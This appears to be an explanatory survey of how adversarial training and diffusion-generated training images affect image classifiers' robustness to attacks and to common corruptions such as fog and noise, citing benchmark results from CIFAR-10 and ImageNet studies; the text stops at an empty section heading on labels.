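# How diffusion-generated training images affect adversarial and corruption robustness

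## Adversarial training, common corruptions and diffusion models

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers judge it by its accuracy on test images not used in its training. Most measurements in this field use two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck. ImageNet has more than a million larger images in 1,000 classes. A classifier with high accuracy on these test sets can still fail on pictures that a person would recognise, either because an attacker has computed tiny changes to mislead it or because of ordinary noise, blur or fog. Robustness means keeping accuracy under such changes, and researchers measure it quite differently for attacks than for ordinary corruptions.

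### Adversarial examples and their limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that networks that do well on new photographs fail on altered ones that look the same as the originals. It suggested that such inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to nearly every test image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the errors to the largely linear behaviour of the networks. If an output depends roughly linearly on thousands of pixel values, tiny changes to those values in the right directions add up to a large change in the output.

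A threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make to an image, and most research uses one of two. A digital image holds three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single value. At 8/255, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, an attacker may change every value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A mid-grey patch at 128 can end up anywhere between 120 and 136, which is hard to notice. The ℓ2 limit caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. This is usually at most 0.5 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only about 2.3 levels, while one who changes a single value can move it by half the range.

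*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses these limits for CIFAR-10 and a tighter ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers chose the limits so that an image's true label should stay the same under any allowed change. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change, against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on the unaltered test set.

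### Training against the worst case

Standard training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make a loss L small on the training images. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training replaces each image x with the worst allowed version of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

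$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here S is the threat model and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that attack.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step, for the ℓ∞ limit, is

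$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, moving every value by a fixed amount α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls any value that has gone past the limit back to it. For example, if a red value is 120 in the original image and the limit is 8, the allowed range is 112 to 128. The search starts at a random point in that range, say 125. If the gradient is positive and α is 2, the value moves to 127. If the gradient is still positive at the next step, the value would reach 129, so the projection returns it to 128. Each step updates all 3,072 values at once.

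For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps of size 2 on each image before every weight update. They then updated the weights as in standard training, using the altered images with their original labels.

Whether seven steps come close to the true worst case has to be tested empirically. For several test images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other attacks using the same gradients would not find much higher losses. Training on a one-step attack, which takes less compute, did not suffice at this limit. The resulting networks overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

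Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide network in these experiments reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%.

### TRADES

Many later systems, including most of those that train on generated images, use a variant of adversarial training that explicitly controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives this variant by dividing the images that count against robust accuracy into two groups. The first group contains images the network misclassifies even without any change. The second contains images the network classifies correctly but that lie so near a decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes)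 that an allowed change moves them across it.

Reducing one of the two kinds of error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of points on a line whose true labels alternate in stripes only as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered points but fails on every point under attack. A classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. Real image classes do not alternate like this, but the example shows that the most accurate classifier need not be the most robust.

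Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

where x′ ranges over the allowed versions of x. The first term is the standard loss on the clean image and rewards the correct label. The second compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the altered one, and so pushes decision boundaries away from the data. In practice the comparison is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of class probabilities departs from another, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out. The second term contains no label, so extra images can contribute to it even when nobody has labelled them.

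The weight β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness. When they raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. Two adversarially trained models can therefore differ in clean accuracy just because their developers chose different weights, which complicates comparisons of their performance on other kinds of images.

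### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

Researchers cannot compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Instead, they run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. A weak attack therefore makes the network look more robust than it is, and many published defences turned out to have been evaluated with weak attacks.

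Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of the trouble to the way researchers used PGD. With a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising, so a longer attack is not necessarily stronger. The usual cross-entropy loss can also make the attack fail. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein examined one published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every colour value. Dividing its output scores by a constant made PGD work again.

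AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that halves itself when progress stalls;
- the same search on a different loss, one that rescaling the outputs does not affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, and so still works where gradients mislead.

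None of AutoAttack's four attacks needs tuning, so a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. Croce and colleagues then made it the standard evaluation for RobustBench, which made results comparable across the field. They exclude classifiers that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop at test time, because a fixed set of attacks can overestimate their robustness. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and the robust accuracy it measures is still an upper bound on the true value.

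### Common corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures how networks cope with ordinary image damage, such as fog, that isn't designed to fool a classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by using software to apply 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. They also released CIFAR-10-C, a version with CIFAR-10 images.

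| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. The damage ranges from barely visible to nearly destroying the picture. Where possible, the software also varies the effect from image to image, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these 15 types, since the benchmark should measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. For tuning, they supply four further types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

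The simplest score is corrupted accuracy: the plain average of accuracy over all types and severities, which RobustBench also uses. For ImageNet-C, many papers report the mean corruption error, or mCE, instead. For each type c, it adds up a network's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

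The mCE is the average of the 15 results, as a percentage, and lower is better. The division matters because some corruption types are harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that AlexNet's error rate is 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changed brightness. Either average can hide large changes on individual types. For example, a gain of 15 points on Gaussian noise and a loss of 15 points on fog leave corrupted accuracy unchanged.

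In early results from the benchmark, ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich then counted only the errors that corruption added beyond each network's errors on clean images. On that relative measure, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. It did better on corrupted images because it was a better classifier overall, but corruption increased its error rate about as much as AlexNet's.

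Adversarial and corruption scores measure different things. Robust accuracy depends on the worst change within a small limit, which the attacker tailors to the network. Corrupted accuracy is an average over changes that are chosen without reference to the network but can be far larger. Brightening a picture by a fifth of the full range moves each colour value by 51 levels, more than six times the 8 levels allowed to an ℓ∞ attacker. A guarantee within the small limit therefore does not cover the brightened picture. Good accuracy on foggy images is also no evidence that a network can withstand an attack.

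### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces new images by removing noise step by step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced DDPM, the first version that researchers widely used to generate images for robustness training. During training, the program adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise by minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each random start leads to a different image, so there is no fixed limit on how many images the model can generate.

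Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) improved both the training and sampling of diffusion models in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. Their model, EDM, needs only 35 network evaluations to generate a CIFAR-10 image. It has an unconditional version and a class-conditional version, in which the user specifies the image's class.

The usual measure of generated image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It passes real and generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and compares the mean and covariance of the network's internal features for the two sets. A low FID means that the generated images, as a collection, resemble the real ones in both typical content and variety. On unconditional CIFAR-10 generation, Ho and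 colleagues reached an FID of 3.17 and Karras and colleagues reached 1.97. Heusel and colleagues showed that noise and blur both raise the FID, so a model with a low score produces images that resemble the clean training set rather than corrupted versions of it.

### The question

Adversarial training can use generated images alongside the original ones. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* with 50 million images from the diffusion model EDM, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. EDM was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the method added no new photographs. Clean accuracy was 93.25%, compared with 88.74% for the best earlier model trained without outside data.

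That second improvement makes results on corrupted images hard to interpret. Suppose an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy rises from 88% to 93% on clean images and from 80% to 85% on corrupted ones. The classifier has improved on both, but its corruption gap, the difference between the two accuracies, is still 8 points.

Two further comparisons help separate these effects. The corruption penalty is the corrupted accuracy of a standard-trained model minus that of an adversarially trained model with the same architecture and data, so it is negative where adversarial training helps. Shifted accuracy is accuracy, with no attacker, on test images that differ in distribution from the training set, whether corrupted by software or newly collected. Effective robustness is how far a model's shifted accuracy lies above or below the value predicted from its clean accuracy. These comparisons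 help show whether generated data reduces the corruption penalty of adversarial training, or whether shifted accuracy rises only as far as clean accuracy does.

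## What adversarial training alone does to accuracy on corrupted images

Published results disagree on whether adversarial training alone raises or lowers accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, adversarially trained networks have scored about 10 points below standard ones. On CIFAR-10-C, results range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 10. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the perturbations that researchers allow during training. The studies agree that adversarial training lowers accuracy on images with fog or low contrast.

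### Losses on ImageNet-C

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested two ImageNet networks that other groups had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. They compared each with a standard-trained network of the same family: ResNet-50, or the deeper ResNet-152. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also had an extra denoising layer, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of training. A selection of their results, in percent accuracy averaged over the five severities:

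| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| All 15 types | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

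Both adversarially trained networks lose nearly all their accuracy on foggy images. Fog and contrast together account for about half of the total accuracy loss in each pair. The rest is spread widely, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost accuracy on 11 of the 15 corruption types. In a separate test of resistance to attacks, Rusak and colleagues measured its clean accuracy at 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for the standard ResNet-50. Adversarial training therefore reduced accuracy more on clean images (14.7 points) than on corrupted ones (10.1 points).

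### Gains on CIFAR-10-C

A year earlier, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) had found the opposite on CIFAR-10-C in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They tested a network released by Mądry and colleagues that was adversarially trained at 8/255. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 80.9%, 4.6 points higher than a standard network's 76.3%. These averages cover 15 corruption types, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of the usual Gaussian noise and frost.

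The largest gains were on glass blur (from 51.1% to 80.2%) and shot noise (from 59.3% to 82.8%). Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.7% on fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% on contrast. These losses grew with the severity of the corruption. In the lightest fog, the adversarially trained network was about 8 points less accurate than the standard network, roughly the same gap as on clean images. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 76.6% for the standard network.

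It is not obvious why resistance to changes of 8 levels should help with noise that is far larger. Ford and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image. Let d be the ℓ2 distance from the image to that boundary, and μ the error rate when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every colour value. Then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

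where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies at σ√3072, or about 5.5, which is more than 20 times farther away. Small changes in d therefore matter a great deal. Doubling it to 0.46 would reduce the error rate under the same noise to about two in a million.

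Real boundaries are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images they examined came close to this relationship. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was an exception. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. The argument also applies only to Gaussian noise, so it is no basis for expecting a gain or a loss on fog.

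Croce and colleagues later found the same overall pattern in the RobustBench collection. CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, especially ℓ2 attacks, tended to be clearly more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than a standard network. Some of those networks also used extra training data, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

### The best perturbation size for corruptions

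Earlier studies mostly tested networks trained with perturbation limits chosen for attack benchmarks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, instead looked for the limit that gives the highest accuracy on corrupted images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at seven ℓ∞ limits, from 0.1/255 to 16/255, and eight ℓ2 limits, from 0.01 to 1. For small limits they used a one-step attack, which takes little compute and does not lead to overfitting at those limits. At 8/255, where a one-step attack does lead to overfitting, they used ten steps of PGD.

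The best ℓ∞ limit was 1/255, an eighth of the usual benchmark setting. It raised corrupted accuracy from 74.6% to 82.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. At 8/255, corrupted accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below standard training. The best ℓ2 limit was 0.1, a fifth of the benchmark setting, with 83.4% corrupted and 93.6% clean accuracy. The results by corruption type show why a small limit is best (in percent accuracy; a limit of 0 is standard training):

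| ℓ2 limit in training | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| All 15 types | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Raising the limit to 0.1 produces almost all of the gain on Gaussian noise. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at the smallest limit tested, 0.01, and keeps falling as the limit grows. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline in average accuracy on corrupted images at larger limits to the loss of accuracy on clean images. At the ℓ2 benchmark setting of 0.5, the network is still 4.8 points more accurate on corrupted images than a standard one.

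Kireev and colleagues chose these limits using the same 15 corruption types they report results on, which could have inflated the gains. They therefore repeated the selection with the benchmark's four extra types and got the same limits on CIFAR-10. The gains also held on a larger network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, where the best ℓ2 limit raised corrupted accuracy from 75.6% to 85.5%.

They also compared adversarial training with a simpler method, adding Gaussian noise to the training images. With noise on every image, corrupted accuracy was 80.5%. With noise on only half of the images, it was 85.0%, higher than the 83.4% from ℓ2 adversarial training. But Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, and training on it also helps with the other two kinds of noise. On the remaining 12 types, training with noise on half of the images averaged 83.9% and adversarial training averaged 83.8%. Standard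 training averaged 80.1% on these types, so adversarial training also helps with corruptions other than noise.

Adding noise to every training image works less well than adversarial training because the network overfits to one amount of noise. Random noise across an image's 3,072 colour values has almost the same ℓ2 size every time, about 2.8 when σ is 0.05, so the network trains on changes of that size and has a higher loss on smaller and larger ones. Adversarial training uses the worst change found anywhere within a size limit, and Kireev and colleagues did not find this overfitting with it. It also helps with changes far larger than the limit. The Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average ℓ2 size of 2.2 to 5.3, more than 20 times the training limit of 0.1.

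### Why the results differ

Perturbation size explains a large part of the disagreement. In the ResNet-18 experiments, raising the perturbation limit from 1/255 to 8/255 turned a gain of 8 points into a loss of about 1. Rusak and colleagues tested networks whose limits had not been tuned for corruptions, so the losses they found do not show how well adversarial training could do on ImageNet with the best limit.

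On ImageNet images, tuning seems to remove the penalty from adversarial training without producing gains like those on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues repeated their search on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and even the best limits raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 47.7% for ℓ∞ and 48.4% for ℓ2. JPEG compression may add to the difference between the datasets, because the public ImageNet-C images were compressed after corruption and the CIFAR-10-C images were not. Ford and colleagues found that one ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise without this extra compression and 10% accurate with it.

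Even on CIFAR-10-C at 8/255, Ford and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points and Kireev and colleagues a loss of 0.8. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. The choice of standard network can also change the result. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) report almost exactly the same scores for their adversarially trained network as Ford and colleagues do for theirs, including 77.0% on contrast. But Yin and colleagues' standard network reached only 82.3% on contrast, compared with 92.2% for Ford and colleagues'. The penalty on contrast is therefore 5 points in Yin and colleagues' study and 15 in Ford and colleagues', and the difference is almost entirely due to the standard networks.

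Whether adversarial training appears to help or hurt robustness to corruption can depend on the scoring method. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77.3% to 81.0% but worsened the mean corruption error from 100 to 108. This error score divides the network's error rate on each corruption by the standard network's, instead of AlexNet's, and averages the ratios. The standard network makes few errors on brightness changes, so a rise in the error rate from 5.1% to 13.0% gives a ratio of 2.6, which weighs heavily in the average.

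### The frequency explanation for fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation for why adversarial training raises accuracy on images corrupted by noise and blur but lowers it on those corrupted by fog and contrast changes. A Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as edges and texture. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies.

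Corruptions differ in which frequencies they change. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, so it has much more high-frequency content than a natural image. Blur removes high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. Such a network would be more accurate on images with noise or blur, but less accurate on images with fog or reduced contrast.

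They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, always with the same ℓ2 norm. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the lowest. When they added random noise limited to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

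Yin and colleagues found much the same pattern without adversarial training when they put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies from its input. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. This is good evidence that reliance on low frequencies is enough to cause losses on fog and contrast.

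The explanation is weaker in the other direction, because training on low-frequency damage did not help with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network learns to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) similarly attributes the failure to noise that destroys the statistics of natural images.

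The ImageNet-C results only partly fit the frequency account. Adversarial training does worst on fog and contrast, as the account predicts, but it does not improve accuracy on noise. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 8 to 11 points on each of the three noise types, and both networks lost heavily on defocus blur. The overall drop in clean accuracy may have hidden any benefit from relying less on fine detail.

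Frequency also doesn't easily explain the results for brightness. Brightening a picture is a low-frequency change because it alters large areas together, yet accuracy on brightened images falls by about as much as clean accuracy does. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yin and colleagues, it fell by 8 points, compared with 9 on clean images and 17 on fog. Unlike brightening, fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring parts of the image. Adversarial training pushes a network to ignore small differences, so it may also make faint but useful ones harder to detect. None of these experiments tests that idea.

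Adversarial training can avoid most of the loss on fog. Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp, which trains on both clean and attacked images but normalises the network's internal signals separately for each kind. At test time it uses only the normalisation settings for clean images. Its accuracy on fog was 88.2%, almost the same as the 88.5% of standard training, and its overall accuracy on corrupted images was 82.9%. Accuracy on the contrast corruption still fell, from 76.4% to 68.6%.

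### Three measures that are easy to confuse

The corruption gap describes a single model, while the corruption penalty compares an adversarially trained model with its standard-trained counterpart. Effective robustness compares one model with a curve fitted to the accuracies of many models, usually standard-trained ones, on clean and shifted data.

The gap and the penalty can point in different directions, as they do in the last of these four experiments (accuracies in percent, gaps and penalties in points):

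| Experiment | Standard: clean / corrupted | Adversarial: clean / corrupted | Gap: standard / adversarial | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 96.3 / 77.3 | 87.3 / 81.0 | 19.0 / 6.3 | −3.7 |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.1 | 95.1 / 74.6 | 93.6 / 83.4 | 20.5 / 10.2 | −8.8 |
| Kireev and colleagues, ImageNet-100, best ℓ2 limit | 86.6 / 47.5 | 86.3 / 48.4 | 39.1 / 37.9 | −0.9 |
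| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.2 / 39.2 | 60.5 / 29.1 | 36.0 / 31.4 | +10.1 |

Adversarial training reduces the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy in all four rows. In the last row, accuracy on corrupted images drops by 10 points, and the gap shrinks only because clean accuracy drops even more. A small gap therefore doesn't imply high accuracy on corrupted images, since a classifier that gives every image the same label has no gap.

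Because effective robustness corrects for clean accuracy, an adversarially trained model can have a positive value and still be less accurate on corrupted images than a standard model. In a hypothetical example, the trend predicts 80% corrupted accuracy for a model with 95% clean accuracy, and 70% for a model with 87%. A standard model scores 95% on clean images and 80% on corrupted ones, exactly on the trend. An adversarially trained model scores 87% and 74%. Its effective robustness is +4 points, but its corrupted accuracy is 6 points lower than the standard model's. Someone choosing between the two for use in bad weather would care about the 6-point difference. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out whether a training method improves corrupted accuracy beyond what its effect on clean accuracy predicts.

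### Measuring the effect of generated data with four models

Finding out whether generated data changes the penalty takes four models. Let S be the corrupted accuracy of standard training and A that of adversarial training, with a subscript of 1 when the training set includes generated data and 0 when it does not. The change in the penalty is

$$\Delta = (S_1 - A_1) - (S_0 - A_0)$$

A negative Δ means that generated data reduces the penalty. Rearranging the terms gives Δ = (S₁ − S₀) − (A₁ − A₀), so the penalty shrinks only if generated data raises accuracy on corrupted images more under adversarial training than under standard training.

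The following numbers are invented. In each case, generated data raises the corrupted accuracy of the adversarially trained model from 76% to 80%.

| Invented case | S₀ | A₀ | Penalty without | S₁ | A₁ | Penalty with | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of training gain equally | 80 | 76 | 4 | 84 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Adversarial training gains more | 80 | 76 | 4 | 81 | 80 | 1 | −3 |
| Standard training gains more | 80 | 76 | 4 | 86 | 80 | 6 | +2 |

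A researcher who trained only the two adversarial models would see the same 4-point improvement every time and could not tell these cases apart.

The comparison is fair only if the four models share an architecture and training schedule, and both adversarially trained models use the same perturbation limit. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, changing the limit from 8/255 to 1/255 raised accuracy on corrupted images by 9 points, enough to hide a modest effect of the data. The formula is also worth applying to each corruption type separately. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10-C, the average penalty is close to zero or negative, so there is little for generated data to remove. On fog, however, the penalty was almost 18 points in the results from Ford and colleagues.

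## How generated images are made, labelled and mixed into training

Most experiments with generated images follow a procedure that Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) set out in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They fit a generator to the original training images, sample new images from it, label them, and run adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images. Later versions differ in where the labels come from, which images researchers discard and how many real images go into each batch. Training also tends to be much longer with generated images, so comparing two published models rarely isolates the effect of the data.

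### The recipe step by step

For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Train a diffusion model on the 50,000 training images. If it cannot produce a chosen class on request, also train a standard classifier on the same images to act as a labeller.
2. Sample between one million and 100 million images and store them.
3. Label each image with the class requested from the generator or, failing that, the class the labeller finds most likely.
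4. Optionally, discard the images that a standard-trained classifier is least sure about.
5. Fill each training batch with real and generated images in a fixed proportion.
6. Attack every image in the batch, real or generated, and update the classifier's weights to lower the loss under attack.
7. After each update, fold the new weights into a running average, and use the averaged weights for testing.

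Steps 5 and 6 minimise a weighted sum of two adversarial losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{real}}\big[\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x,y)\big]+(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\,\sim\,\text{generated}}\big[\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x,\hat y)\big]$$

Here ρ is the share of real images in a batch, ŷ is the label of a generated image, and ℓ_adv is an adversarial loss, usually TRADES. Setting ρ = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, and with ρ = 0 the network trains on generated images alone.

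The network processes generated and real images the same way. Before the attack, Wang and colleagues pad each image's edges, crop it back to its original size and flip some images horizontally. No step adds noise, blur or fog, so any improvement on corrupted images must be indirect.

The running average in step 7 follows the rule

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Gowal et al. and Wang et al. both set τ to 0.995, so the weights from 138 updates ago count half as much as the current ones. An epoch of 50,000 images has about 98 updates at a batch size of 512, so the average mostly reflects the last few epochs and smooths out the jumps between individual updates.

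Both groups also hold back 1,024 real training images. During training, they test the network on these images with a 40-step PGD attack and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy.

### The DDPM and EDM versions

Gowal and colleagues used DDPM, which does not let the user choose a class. Two years later, Wang and colleagues replaced it with the class-conditional version of EDM and changed little else in the training procedure. The main settings for CIFAR-10 were:

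| | Gowal and colleagues (2021) | Wang and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | DDPM, unconditional | EDM, class-conditional |
| Labels | From a standard-trained classifier | The class requested from the generator |
| Filtering | None for DDPM images | Best 20% of 5 million for the 1-million set, none for larger sets |
| Generated images | 1 million or 100 million | 1 million to 50 million |
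| Real share of each batch | Tuned for each generator | 30% with 1 million images, 20% with more |
| Loss | TRADES | TRADES with β = 5 |
| Attack steps in training | 10 | 10 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 to 2,048 |
| Epochs | 400, or 2,000 with 100 million images | 400 to 2,400 |
| Networks | ResNet-18, Wide-ResNet-28-10, Wide-ResNet-70-16 | Wide-ResNet-28-10, Wide-ResNet-70-16 |

Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 36 million weights and Wide-ResNet-70-16 has 267 million. The larger network produced the best scores in both studies.

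With EDM, Wang and colleagues measured an FID of 35.5 after five sampling steps, 2.5 after ten and 1.82 after 20. More steps made the FID slightly worse (1.88 at 40), so they used 20.

They chose the TRADES weight β based on robust accuracy alone. With one million generated images, raising β from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and did not raise robust accuracy. Lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 point. Someone who cared more about clean accuracy might well prefer the lower setting. They also used label smoothing, which shifts a little of the target probability from the labelled class to the others. Smoothing of 0.1 added 0.7 points to clean accuracy and 0.5 to robust accuracy.

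Generating the images takes less processor time than training on them. Wang and colleagues needed 10.9 hours on four A100 graphics processors to sample five million images, which implies about 109 hours for 50 million. Training the larger network took about ten minutes per epoch on eight such processors, or roughly 330 hours for 2,000 epochs. Sampling therefore uses about a sixth as many processor-hours as training.

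Sampling also only has to be done once, because both groups released their images. Many later experiments reuse them, which makes training methods easier to compare, but several results may therefore depend on the quirks of one set of generated images.

### Labels and label errors

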